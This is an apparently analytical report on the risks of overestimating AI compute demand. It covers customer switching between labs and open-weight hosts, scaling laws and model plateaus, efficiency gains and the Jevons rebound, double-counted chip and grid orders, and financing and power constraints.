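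Anthropic's price cuts explain only a little of its slowdown, because without them its revenue would have grown about five percentage points faster in the third quarter. Customers who moved to cheaper Claude models or to OpenAI could account for more. The second quarter may also have been unusually strong because Anthropic received the SpaceX capacity in May and could serve customers it had been rationing.

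AI companies can lose customers quickly. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, and businesses told Kharazian that their contracts with AI companies rarely commit them to spending more than usual. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

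Lost customers can also come back quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and Mowshowitz expected Opus 5.5 to revive the company's growth in the fourth quarter. A company's market share can rise and fall more than once during an 18-month lead time, so today's share is a poor guide to how much compute the company will need when an order arrives.

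### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many hosting companies compete to offer it cheaply. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to different models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of the gateway's tokens in June but accounted for just under 4 percent of the spending. Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, handled most of the open-weight tokens. By August open-weight models handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

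Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Only 6.1 percent of AI-using businesses on Ramp paid in July for platforms that host open models, and first-time buyers still chose the big American companies.

Vercel's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much compute a customer uses after switching. In June Anthropic had 32 percent of the tokens and 61 percent of the spending, so it earned about 14 times as much per token as open-weight models did. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for serving customers.

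If an open-weight host charges $1 for a given number of tokens, Anthropic charges about $14 and spends at most $2.50 of that on compute. Suppose the host spends 75 cents of its $1 on compute. A customer who switches then pays 7 percent as much but still uses at least 30 percent as much compute, measured in dollars. The 75 cents is a guess, and Vercel's customers may not be typical of Anthropic's. Still, a planner who assumed that compute falls as much as spending would overstate the drop in compute demand.

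### One company's low end and the industry's

The company in the earlier example planned to use 3 gigawatts for inference and 7 for training and research. Suppose it loses half its customers and cuts both in half, to a total of 5 gigawatts. The effect on the industry's total depends on where the customers go.

| Where half the customers go | Company's compute | Compute added elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
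| A rival that runs and develops models in the same way | 5 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| A host of open-weight models that uses 30% as much compute per task | 5 GW | 0.45 GW | 5.45 GW |
| Nowhere, because they stop using AI | 5 GW | 0 | 5 GW |

The industry's demand stays the same if customers leave for a rival lab, but if they leave for an open-weight host, it falls almost as much as if they had stopped using AI. This is mainly because the company cuts 3.5 gigawatts of research and the host does no research. If investors kept paying for the company's full research program, the total would be 8.95 gigawatts. The table doesn't include any extra work that customers do because open models are cheap.

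At the end of 2025, no single lab used enough compute to determine world demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which was 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then operating. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent, and the five labs with the most compute probably had less than half. If OpenAI had suddenly needed only half its compute and nobody else had wanted the rest, world demand would have fallen by 5 to 8 percent. These estimates are tentative, partly because Epoch AI doesn't know how many of the chips sold were already running.

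However, the largest labs are becoming more important to chip makers. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing that much faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. The low end of either company's forecast would then make up a much larger part of the industry's low end.

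Investors seem to have made a similar distinction when the Journal's report on OpenAI came out. Shares in CoreWeave and Oracle, which rent data centers to OpenAI, fell about 7 percent, while shares in Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply many AI companies, fell 3 to 4 percent.

A lab can also rent its chips to a rival, as SpaceX did with Anthropic. This works well when other labs are short of compute. If adoption slowed everywhere, many labs would have spare chips at once, and none could expect a good price for them.

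### Telling slow adoption from lost customers

Falling prices can reduce revenue under either explanation, so planners need evidence about use as well as sales.

| Observation | If customers adopt AI slowly | If customers move to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Work done across all providers | Growth slows | Growth continues |
| Rivals' sales, adjusted for price cuts | Weak | Strong |
| What customers buy after cutting back | Less AI overall | More from another provider |
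| Rental price of chips | Falls | Holds up, unless rivals need much less compute per task |
| Sales after the company releases a better model | Recover little | Can recover quickly |

Tokens are an imperfect measure of work. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens at OpenRouter came from cached prompts, text that a system has already processed and can reuse with little computation. A planner who counts cached tokens like other tokens will overestimate how fast the need for compute is growing.

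By these tests, Anthropic's third quarter looks more like lost business and cheaper tokens than a general halt in adoption, since Ramp's customers used more tokens and OpenAI grew quickly. But adoption was also slow among ordinary firms. The median business on Ramp increased its monthly spending by only 93 cents per employee in October, and growth among the heaviest spenders could hide that weakness for some time. Anthropic's sales staff could learn more by contacting the largest customers that cut their use and asking where the work went. Revenue is so concentrated that a few dozen conversations might cover much of it.

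## Models that stop improving, or need less compute per task

An AI company can keep its customers, win new ones, and still need far fewer chips than it ordered. This could happen if its models stop improving, which would remove the reason for ever larger training runs, or if researchers find ways to do the same work with much less compute. Krishna Rao mentioned a plateau in his interview, but not efficiency gains. A plateau weakens demand for what the company sells. Efficiency gains could reduce or increase the total compute it needs, because they lower its costs and can increase demand.

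### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute and data. Researchers measure these errors as loss, also called log-perplexity. They test the model on text it has never seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A model with a loss of 0.99 is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 options.

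A common form of the law is

L(C) = F + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, F is a floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results.

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* put the exponent b at about 0.05 for compute and left out the loss floor. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses the paper's curves to argue that models scale poorly with resources. Models can plateau even when the law holds exactly, because the next improvement may cost more than anyone will pay, or a lower loss may stop giving models abilities that customers want.

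### What a plateau would do to an order

The compute buyer in the premortem example runs 2 gigawatts in December 2026 and has ordered 10 for June 2028. Suppose it uses 0.6 of its 2 gigawatts for inference and 1.4 for training and research, and plans to increase both fivefold. If models stop improving, managers might hold training and research at 1.4 gigawatts. If inference still grew as planned, the company would need 4.4 gigawatts in total. If inference grew at only half the planned rate, the company would need 2.7, and the premortem statement would have come true.

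As in the earlier thought experiment, training demand would probably fall before inference demand, because customers would still be finding uses for existing models. Judging by OpenAI's own staff, that use could grow a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62 percent from September, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If the median researcher caught up with the 90th percentile, their use would rise nearly tenfold without any better model. These researchers don't pay for the AI themselves, so paying customers would probably catch up more slowly.

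Training demand might also take a while to fall. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. At the SpaceX site in Memphis, 300 megawatts power 220,000 chips, so a gigawatt would power about 730,000. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in four days. The final training runs of released models therefore account for a small part of Anthropic's gigawatts. Experiments and unreleased models probably use most of the rest of its research compute, and this work could continue until managers gave up trying to make the models improve again.

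### How fast models are improving

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller degree to AI doing some of the research.

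OpenAI expects further new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 pace, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, that reduction would take about five times as much training compute, or the equivalent in better algorithms and data. The true exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different, but the estimate suggests why a company that wants those abilities keeps ordering chips.

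By its own figures, OpenAI's compute grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, even though model improvement appeared to be leveling off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the models with the largest known training runs, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. A planner could reasonably have concluded from such evidence that training demand was about to fall.

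The models were improving in a way that loss doesn't measure. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out later reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

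| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index.

Progress since then has been fast by most measures. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen by 14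 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, three showed a similar acceleration. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It saw no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

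According to Sozai's transcript, Rao said that Anthropic's researchers compare a new model's loss with the previous model's during training. An AI company would therefore learn of a pretraining plateau months before its customers or chip suppliers did.

### Why returns could still fall

The best argument for expecting a slowdown is that the recent accelerations may each have been a one-time gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025; neither company sped up twice. Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did, rather than from AI starting to make AI research faster and faster.

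OpenAI's falling loss may have a similar explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of research improvements took effect together, and the company had plenty of unused compute for larger runs. Once it has used up this backlog, the loss could fall slowly again.

The measurement is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI's sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score. But Microsoft's MAI-2 base model, using the same division into tokens, scored 0.819 on the same code, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes an error peculiar to OpenAI's models less likely.

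Reinforcement learning could also run into a limit. While it used only a small part of training compute, companies could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It put the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.5 months, and METR's November figure is almost the same, so the slowdown has not come yet.

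Good data could also become scarce. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* presents a study in which Patel and Han compared the contributions of better data and better model designs from 2019 to 2025. They attributed most of the progress to data, but they worked at a small scale, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Progress may also depend on spending that can't grow at its present rate for long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, so both findings can be true. If Imas and Garicano are right, a company that had to cut its research budget would soon see its models improve more slowly.

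For inference demand, the most worrying possibility is that models keep improving at tasks with checkable answers but not at the other things customers need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on real research tasks up to about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far shorter than the tasks in METR's tests. Still, models are getting better at real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

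Pretraining stalled at OpenAI for nearly three of the four years in its record, so a planner ordering for mid-2028 should treat a stall in one training method as quite likely. A stall large enough to cut training demand is much less likely because, as Patrick O'Shaughnessy pointed out to Rao, pretraining, later training and reasoning would all have to stop improving at once.

### Price and compute per task

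Efficiency is harder to track because outsiders can see prices but usually not the compute behind them. A company can cut its price because it needs fewer chips per task, because its chips have become cheaper, or because it accepts a smaller profit. Only the first reduces the number of chips it needs for the same work.

Forethought estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model to a given loss by about a factor of 3 each year. Inference prices have fallen faster. *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, cites a late 2024 estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the cost of a given level of performance was falling tenfold a year. Trask attributes an 86 percent annual reduction, or a factor of about 7, to software, which leaves a factor of 1.4 a year for cheaper and better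 hardware.

These rates are averages over several years, and recent changes have been uneven. OpenAI's price cut in July 2026 was fivefold, while Anthropic's in September was only 20 percent. Rao said efficiency gains also varied from one version of Opus to the next, and that Anthropic makes further improvements between releases.

Response times give outsiders some evidence of how much compute a model uses. Epoch AI measured how long four GPT and Claude models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths, with reasoning switched off. The time rose almost in proportion to prompt length for Claude, but more steeply for GPT. This suggests that the two companies' models use different amounts of compute on long documents, so moving such work from one company to the other could change the number of chips needed even if the price is the same.

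Software gains can also reach a buyer faster than hardware gains. Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers and writes its own compilers to get more from each specialized chip, but a better chip helps only after it is made and installed. Within days, engineers can apply some software improvements to every chip the company already has. For a buyer with an 18-month lead time, software is therefore the more likely source of a sudden surplus.

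Efficiency gains are also part of the reason companies expect models to keep improving. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) adds time and efficiency to the usual scaling laws and finds that without continuing efficiency gains, further progress could take millennia of training or impossibly large numbers of chips. A company that needs a third as much compute for its old training run will usually use the saved compute to train a better model. Efficiency gains are therefore most likely to leave chips idle when they come in inference, or in training after models stop improving.

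### The rebound formula

How much of an inference saving survives depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose that the amount of work they want is

work = A·p^(−e)

where p is the price of a task, A is a constant and e is the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 1 percent price cut brings about 0.7 percent more work.

Now let the compute needed for each task fall by a factor k, and let competition force companies to pass on the whole saving, so that the price also falls by k. Work rises by k^e, while each task needs 1/k as much compute. Total compute therefore changes by a factor of

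k^e / k = k^(e−1)

If compute per task falls by a factor of 10 (k = 10) and the elasticity of demand (e) is 0.7, total compute halves. If e is 1, total compute stays the same, and if e is 1.3, it doubles. The doubling is an example of the Jevons paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were leading Britain to burn more coal.

The company with 10 gigawatts on order can use the formula to find when efficiency alone would cut its need below 3 gigawatts. For an unplanned tenfold gain that applies to all its compute, the elasticity would have to be below about 0.48, which means a tenfold price cut would bring less than three times as much work from customers.

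The formula assumes that price falls by the same factor as compute per task. If price falls by a different factor, m, total compute is multiplied by m^e/k.

| Compute per task | Price per task | Total compute if e = 0.7 | Total compute if e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold | Falls tenfold | 0.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Falls tenfold | Falls fivefold | 0.3 times | 0.8 times |
| Falls tenfold | Stays the same | 0.1 times | 0.1 times |
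| Stays the same | Falls fivefold | 3.1 times | 8.1 times |

In the second row, compute falls even with an elasticity of 1.3, because the price is twice what it would be if the company had passed on the whole saving. In the last row, a price war with no technical progress sharply raises the need for chips as long as someone covers the losses. Both rows have the same fivefold price cut, so a planner who saw only the price could not tell them apart.

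Software can cut compute per task in a week, but customers need months to build products around a lower price. If the elasticity is 0.3 in the first few months and 1.3 after two years, a tenfold efficiency gain first cuts total compute demand to a fifth of its original level, and later raises it to twice the original level. A company with large payments due in those first months could run out of money before demand recovered.

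### DeepSeek and the price cuts

The best-known test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap model that reasoned about as well as the leading American ones. Investors took this to mean that the world would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. Anthropic had the first closing of one of its funding rounds that same day. Rao recalled people asking whether they should completely rewrite how they thought about AI, but Anthropic still completed the closing.

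Demand for AI compute did not collapse as expected after DeepSeek's release. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and chip rental prices rose in 2026. The tripling is weak evidence of a rebound, since buyers had ordered many of the chips before the release. The higher rental prices are better evidence because they reflect continued demand for chips a year later.

Neither fact gives the elasticity. Trask puts DeepSeek's efficiency gain at 25- to 50-fold. If the whole industry had gained 25-fold and passed the saving on, and nothing else had changed demand, a tripling of compute would imply an elasticity of about 1.34. But models improved that year, and many more firms began using them. If those changes alone would have raised compute tenfold, the same tripling would imply an elasticity of 0.63. The investors who expected a collapse were wrong, but the elasticity could have been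 above or below one.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million input tokens. Rao said customers had been using cheaper Sonnet models for problems that needed Opus, and that after the cut consumption rose "way way more than what you would have expected." He called this the Jevons paradox but gave no figures.

To show a rebound in compute, Anthropic would have to count the tokens customers used on all its models, because a customer who moved a job from Sonnet to Opus raised Opus use but lowered Sonnet use. Opus 4.5 was also better than its predecessor, so some customers would have used it more even at the old price. Others may have come from OpenAI, which would raise Anthropic's need for chips without raising the industry's by as much. For these reasons, the elasticity one company sees after a price cut is usually higher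 than that of the whole market.

Business customers seem to have responded more modestly to the 2026 price cuts. In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens while their spending hardly grew. If only price had changed, flat spending would mean an elasticity of about one, since use would have risen just enough to offset the lower price. But new models and new uses should have raised spending even at constant prices, so the price elasticity was probably below one in those two months.

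OpenAI's run-rate revenue rose more than 70 percent in the third quarter despite its July price cut. If all of that revenue had come from tokens whose price fell fivefold, customers would have used at least 8.5 times as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 1.3. But OpenAI also sells subscriptions at fixed prices, and it was winning customers from Anthropic, so this figure is too high for the market as a whole.

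Some price cuts don't fit the formula. In October OpenAI began giving subscribers on its larger plans credits for its developer service equal to what they pay for the plan. Willison, a software developer who subscribes to OpenAI, wrote that he might release some public demonstrations because the credits would cover their cost. Until he uses up his credits, additional tokens cost him nothing, so only his time and ideas limit how many he uses.

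### Is most AI compute wasted?

Trask believes the efficiency gains still to come are far larger than DeepSeek's. He argues that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, then 90 percent of what the old version used was waste. AI companies tolerated the waste because they were racing. A company that could train a model in three months for $100 million, or in eight months for $10 million, would sensibly spend the $100 million. Now that compute is scarce, he expects companies to remove the waste, and he thinks forecasters who extend past growth in chip demand are missing this.

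He estimates the waste in three parts. An older model such as GPT-3 uses all its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to produce every token, much as if a librarian read every book in the building to answer a question about chess. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Trask thinks that going much further could save another factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Models also have 10 to 40 times as many parameters as they need, because the extra ones help them learn. And companies train new models from scratch when they could update a small reasoning core and let it look up facts. Trask takes training to be five-sevenths of a leading company's compute and removes all of it, leaving two-sevenths. His lower estimate of the total saving is

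1 / (2/7 × 1/4,000 × 1/10) = 140,000

His upper estimate is 5.46 billion. Trask acknowledges that his figures are crude.

The first factor is the weakest because it comes from the number of books and pages in libraries, and nobody knows whether a model can divide its knowledge that finely and still answer well. The factors also overlap. If a model already leaves most of its parameters idle for each token, removing the idle ones saves memory but little computation, so Trask can't simply multiply the two savings.

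Trask also warns that the saving could arrive as fast as a software update, but the kind of change he has in mind would more likely spread over months or years, with some advance notice. Better code for running an existing model can arrive that fast. To change which parameters a model uses for each token, a company usually has to train a new model, which customers then have to test and adopt.

The remaining objection is the rebound effect. With a 140,000-fold gain, an elasticity of 0.9 would cut compute to 31 percent of its former level, while an elasticity of 1.1 would more than triple it. No one can measure elasticity that precisely, and it is unlikely to stay constant while prices fall so far. If Trask is right about the waste, the formula is almost no help in predicting demand.

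His argument is more useful for gains of the size researchers have already achieved. A planner who leaves out even a tenfold gain in inference efficiency, because demand has always rebounded after such gains, is relying on an elasticity observed mainly during a shortage.

### Why a strong rebound may not last

In a shortage, companies use every chip they have, and an efficiency gain lets them serve customers they had been turning away. Total compute stays at the limit of supply, which looks like a full rebound even if demand responds weakly to price.

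Suppose a company has 3 gigawatts for inference, but its customers would use 4.5 at current prices, and the price elasticity of demand stays at 0.7 throughout. If compute per task and price both halve, the compute that customers want falls to 3.7 gigawatts. All the chips are still busy, so the planner may wrongly conclude that savings always lead to more use. Once compute per task and price have fallen by a factor of 3.9, the waiting list is gone. Once they have fallen by a factor of ten, customers want only 2.3 gigawatts, and almost a quarter of the chips are idle.

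Elasticity can also fall as AI gets cheaper, because compute is only part of what a task costs. A firm that has a model draft a contract still pays a lawyer to check it. Suppose AI accounts for 80 percent of a task's cost and checking for 20 percent, and that demand has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the total cost. A tenfold cut in the price of the AI lowers the total cost to 28 percent of the original. Customers want about 13 times as much work, and total compute rises by 28 percent. A second tenfold cut lowers the total cost only to 21 percent of the original, because checking now makes up most of it. Work rises by another 81 percent, but total compute falls by 82 percent.

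An efficiency gain is more likely to leave chips idle if models stop improving, because better models could prevent this by making the checking unnecessary. In the example, a planner who expected the second gain to have the same effect as the first would order about seven times as much compute as the company needed.

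## Double-counted orders and limits of money, power and law

Slow adoption, lost customers, a plateau and efficiency gains all change how much compute an AI company wants. The industry can also end up with less compute than expected because forecasters counted the same demand twice, or because companies can't finance, power or lawfully use the chips they want. Double counting makes a forecast too high without changing what anyone needs. Shortages of money and power mostly reduce how much compute a company gets, though its customers may want as much as ever.

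### Chip makers counting on the same buyers

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Semafor conference that many companies now make AI chips and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He said these chipmakers were all negotiating with the same parts suppliers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). The Chinese report *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (格隆汇, 2026) adds his explanation that for a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning production could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need.

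Suppose an AI company needs 10 gigawatts of chips and is talking to three chip makers. If each plans to fill the whole order, together they prepare 30 gigawatts. If each scales its plans to what it thinks is a 60 percent chance of winning the order, they still prepare 18.

Firm contracts further up the supply chain don't prevent double counting. Micron, which makes memory, already has commitments for more than 75 percent of its shipments in fiscal 2027, according to Duprey. But if three chip makers each sign for memory because each expects to win the same data center, the memory maker has three binding orders when only one is needed. The contracts then determine who pays for the surplus. Nvidia is exposed to this risk. It had $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees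 to corner the AI market*. In August its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, reportedly worried about the volumes it had promised to buy while large cloud companies were turning to other chips.

There was no surplus yet in November. Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, said demand exceeded supply, and Micron could not say when the two would balance. *Heroes have flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman himself called the data center buildout solid. Any double counting would become visible when the extra chips reach the market, a year or more after suppliers commit to making them. That possibility belongs in the low end of a chip maker's forecast. An AI company would probably benefit, since suppliers with unsold chips cut their prices.

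### Grid requests for data centers that may never open

Forecasters can make the same mistake with electricity. In Britain, grid companies had contracted to connect 41 gigawatts of new demand by November 2024 and 125 by June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem. The country's peak demand is 45 gigawatts. About 73 of the 125 gigawatts are for data centers, and much of the rest is for hydrogen plants, industry and transport. The data centers, some 315 projects, would cost £693 billion to build, or 23 percent of a year's national output.

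Ofgem describes developers who hold several projects on different sites, because any site may fail to get land, planning permission or power. Others want a grid connection mainly because it makes their land more valuable, and hope to sell to someone who will build. Ofgem doesn't attribute the rise to developers filing several requests for one project. At least 9 gigawatts of the data centers in the queue began as battery projects.

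A portfolio of sites can inflate the total as much as duplicate filings can. If each site has an independent one-in-three chance of success, a developer who needs one data center must apply for six sites to be 90 percent sure of getting it. Holding a place in the queue costs very little, so the developer has no reason to apply for only the three sites that would yield one success on average.

Ofgem has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for projects above 40 megawatts. Developers would get it back once the site has power and lose it if they drop out. A developer who applied for six sites of 100 megawatts and dropped five would lose between £119 million and £356 million. The data center costs about £950 million, so the fee would make six applications a poor strategy.

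The evidence for repeat filings is better in the United States, where many utilities serve neighboring areas. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* describes "phantom" requests, in which developers file multiple or duplicate applications. Peter Freed, who once directed Meta's energy strategy, says technology companies receive the same project in several bids, according to Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*. Energy Central's *'Phantom' data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs* reports that AEP Ohio removed about 30 percent of its pipeline when utilities tightened their rules. Texas now requires large users to disclose duplicate applications, according to an energy executive writing in Power Magazine.

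Projects that nobody intends to build can also delay real ones, which can reduce the compute that serious buyers obtain. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator designed its process to handle 40 to 50 large projects but received 225 new requests in 2025. By the time engineers finish studying one data center, others have joined the queue nearby and the results are out of date.

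### OpenAI's revised spending plan

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and news reports compared this with an earlier figure of $1.4 trillion. The two figures probably don't cover the same things, since Futurism describes the larger as "spend commitments" and the smaller as "total compute spend." Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion was spread over about eight years, or until about 2033. If it were spread evenly, $875 billion would fall by the end of 2030, and less if spending rises over time. On that basis OpenAI cut its plan by at most a third.

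It is also unclear how much of the larger figure was ever binding. In an article that Globes published in Hebrew in late 2025, The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI had committed to $650 billion of computing costs in its deals with Nvidia and Oracle, and perhaps close to $1 trillion including other suppliers.

In April 2026 OpenAI still planned to have 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. The Journal's article had put the cost of 250 gigawatts at more than $10 trillion, or $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price 30 gigawatts would cost $1.2 trillion, twice the revised budget. A company that rents capacity can have it in 2030 and pay much of the bill later, so a lower spending figure doesn't necessarily mean proportionally fewer chips.

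By the autumn, OpenAI's projection through 2030 had risen to about $750 billion, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. A planner who took the February figure as a sign of weak demand would have had to revise that view within the year. Sarah Friar reportedly worried that OpenAI might not be able to afford its future compute, which suggests that the company was limiting how much it would obtain. Such a cut mostly affects chips due after the next 12 to 18 months.

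### Borrowing against future demand

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) examines whether AI companies can keep growing on borrowed money. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, the company can sell the chips or lease them to someone else. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders advance the money in about 16 stages as chips arrive. A similar arrangement, with Google's support, raised $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites.

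Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Its best evidence is the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support. They charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest supported part, $24 billion. Paying the higher rate on that part would cost an extra $660 million a year, which a company with Anthropic's revenue could afford. But the fact that investors bought $4.5 billion of unsupported debt doesn't show that they would have bought $34.5 billion of it.

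Suppliers' willingness to share the risk has since become less certain. In August, Nvidia announced that Wall Street firms would mobilize $500 billion to finance its customers. By mid-November the firms had deployed none of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. Nvidia offered to guarantee at most 25 percent of a project's cost, while Broadcom had covered about 85 percent of the Anthropic deal. Lenders had also grown warier of AI companies with weak credit.

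Huang left Nvidia on November 12. A JPMorgan analyst says in *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026) that his departure could make new deals slower or more expensive. Small cloud providers that borrow to buy chips and rent them out are most at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI rent some of their compute from such companies, so they are exposed too.

A credit squeeze can stop new projects within months, but users are affected only when those data centers would have opened. A squeeze would also probably coincide with weaker demand for compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if AI investments fail to produce revenue, companies may sharply reduce them, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially. Both the need for compute and the money to buy it would then fall, so a planner should treat them as correlated.

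### Chips, power and longer lead times

A data center needs chips, memory, servers, a building and electricity, and the scarcest of them limits its capacity. A company with 10 gigawatts of chips and 6 gigawatts of powered buildings can run only 6 gigawatts of chips. Altman said that memory, server assembly, data center space and "some random component" had each held OpenAI back at different times, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026). A planner who removes one bottleneck may therefore add only a little capacity before reaching the next.

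Intel expects the memory shortage to last at least through 2027, and the memory maker SK Hynix has said it could continue until 2030. Memory makers have reason to expand carefully. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in the 2023 downturn, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, and a new factory pays off only if today's demand outlasts several generations of chips. Electrical equipment is also scarce. Tangermann cites reports in April that companies had delayed or canceled about half of the data centers due to open in the United States.

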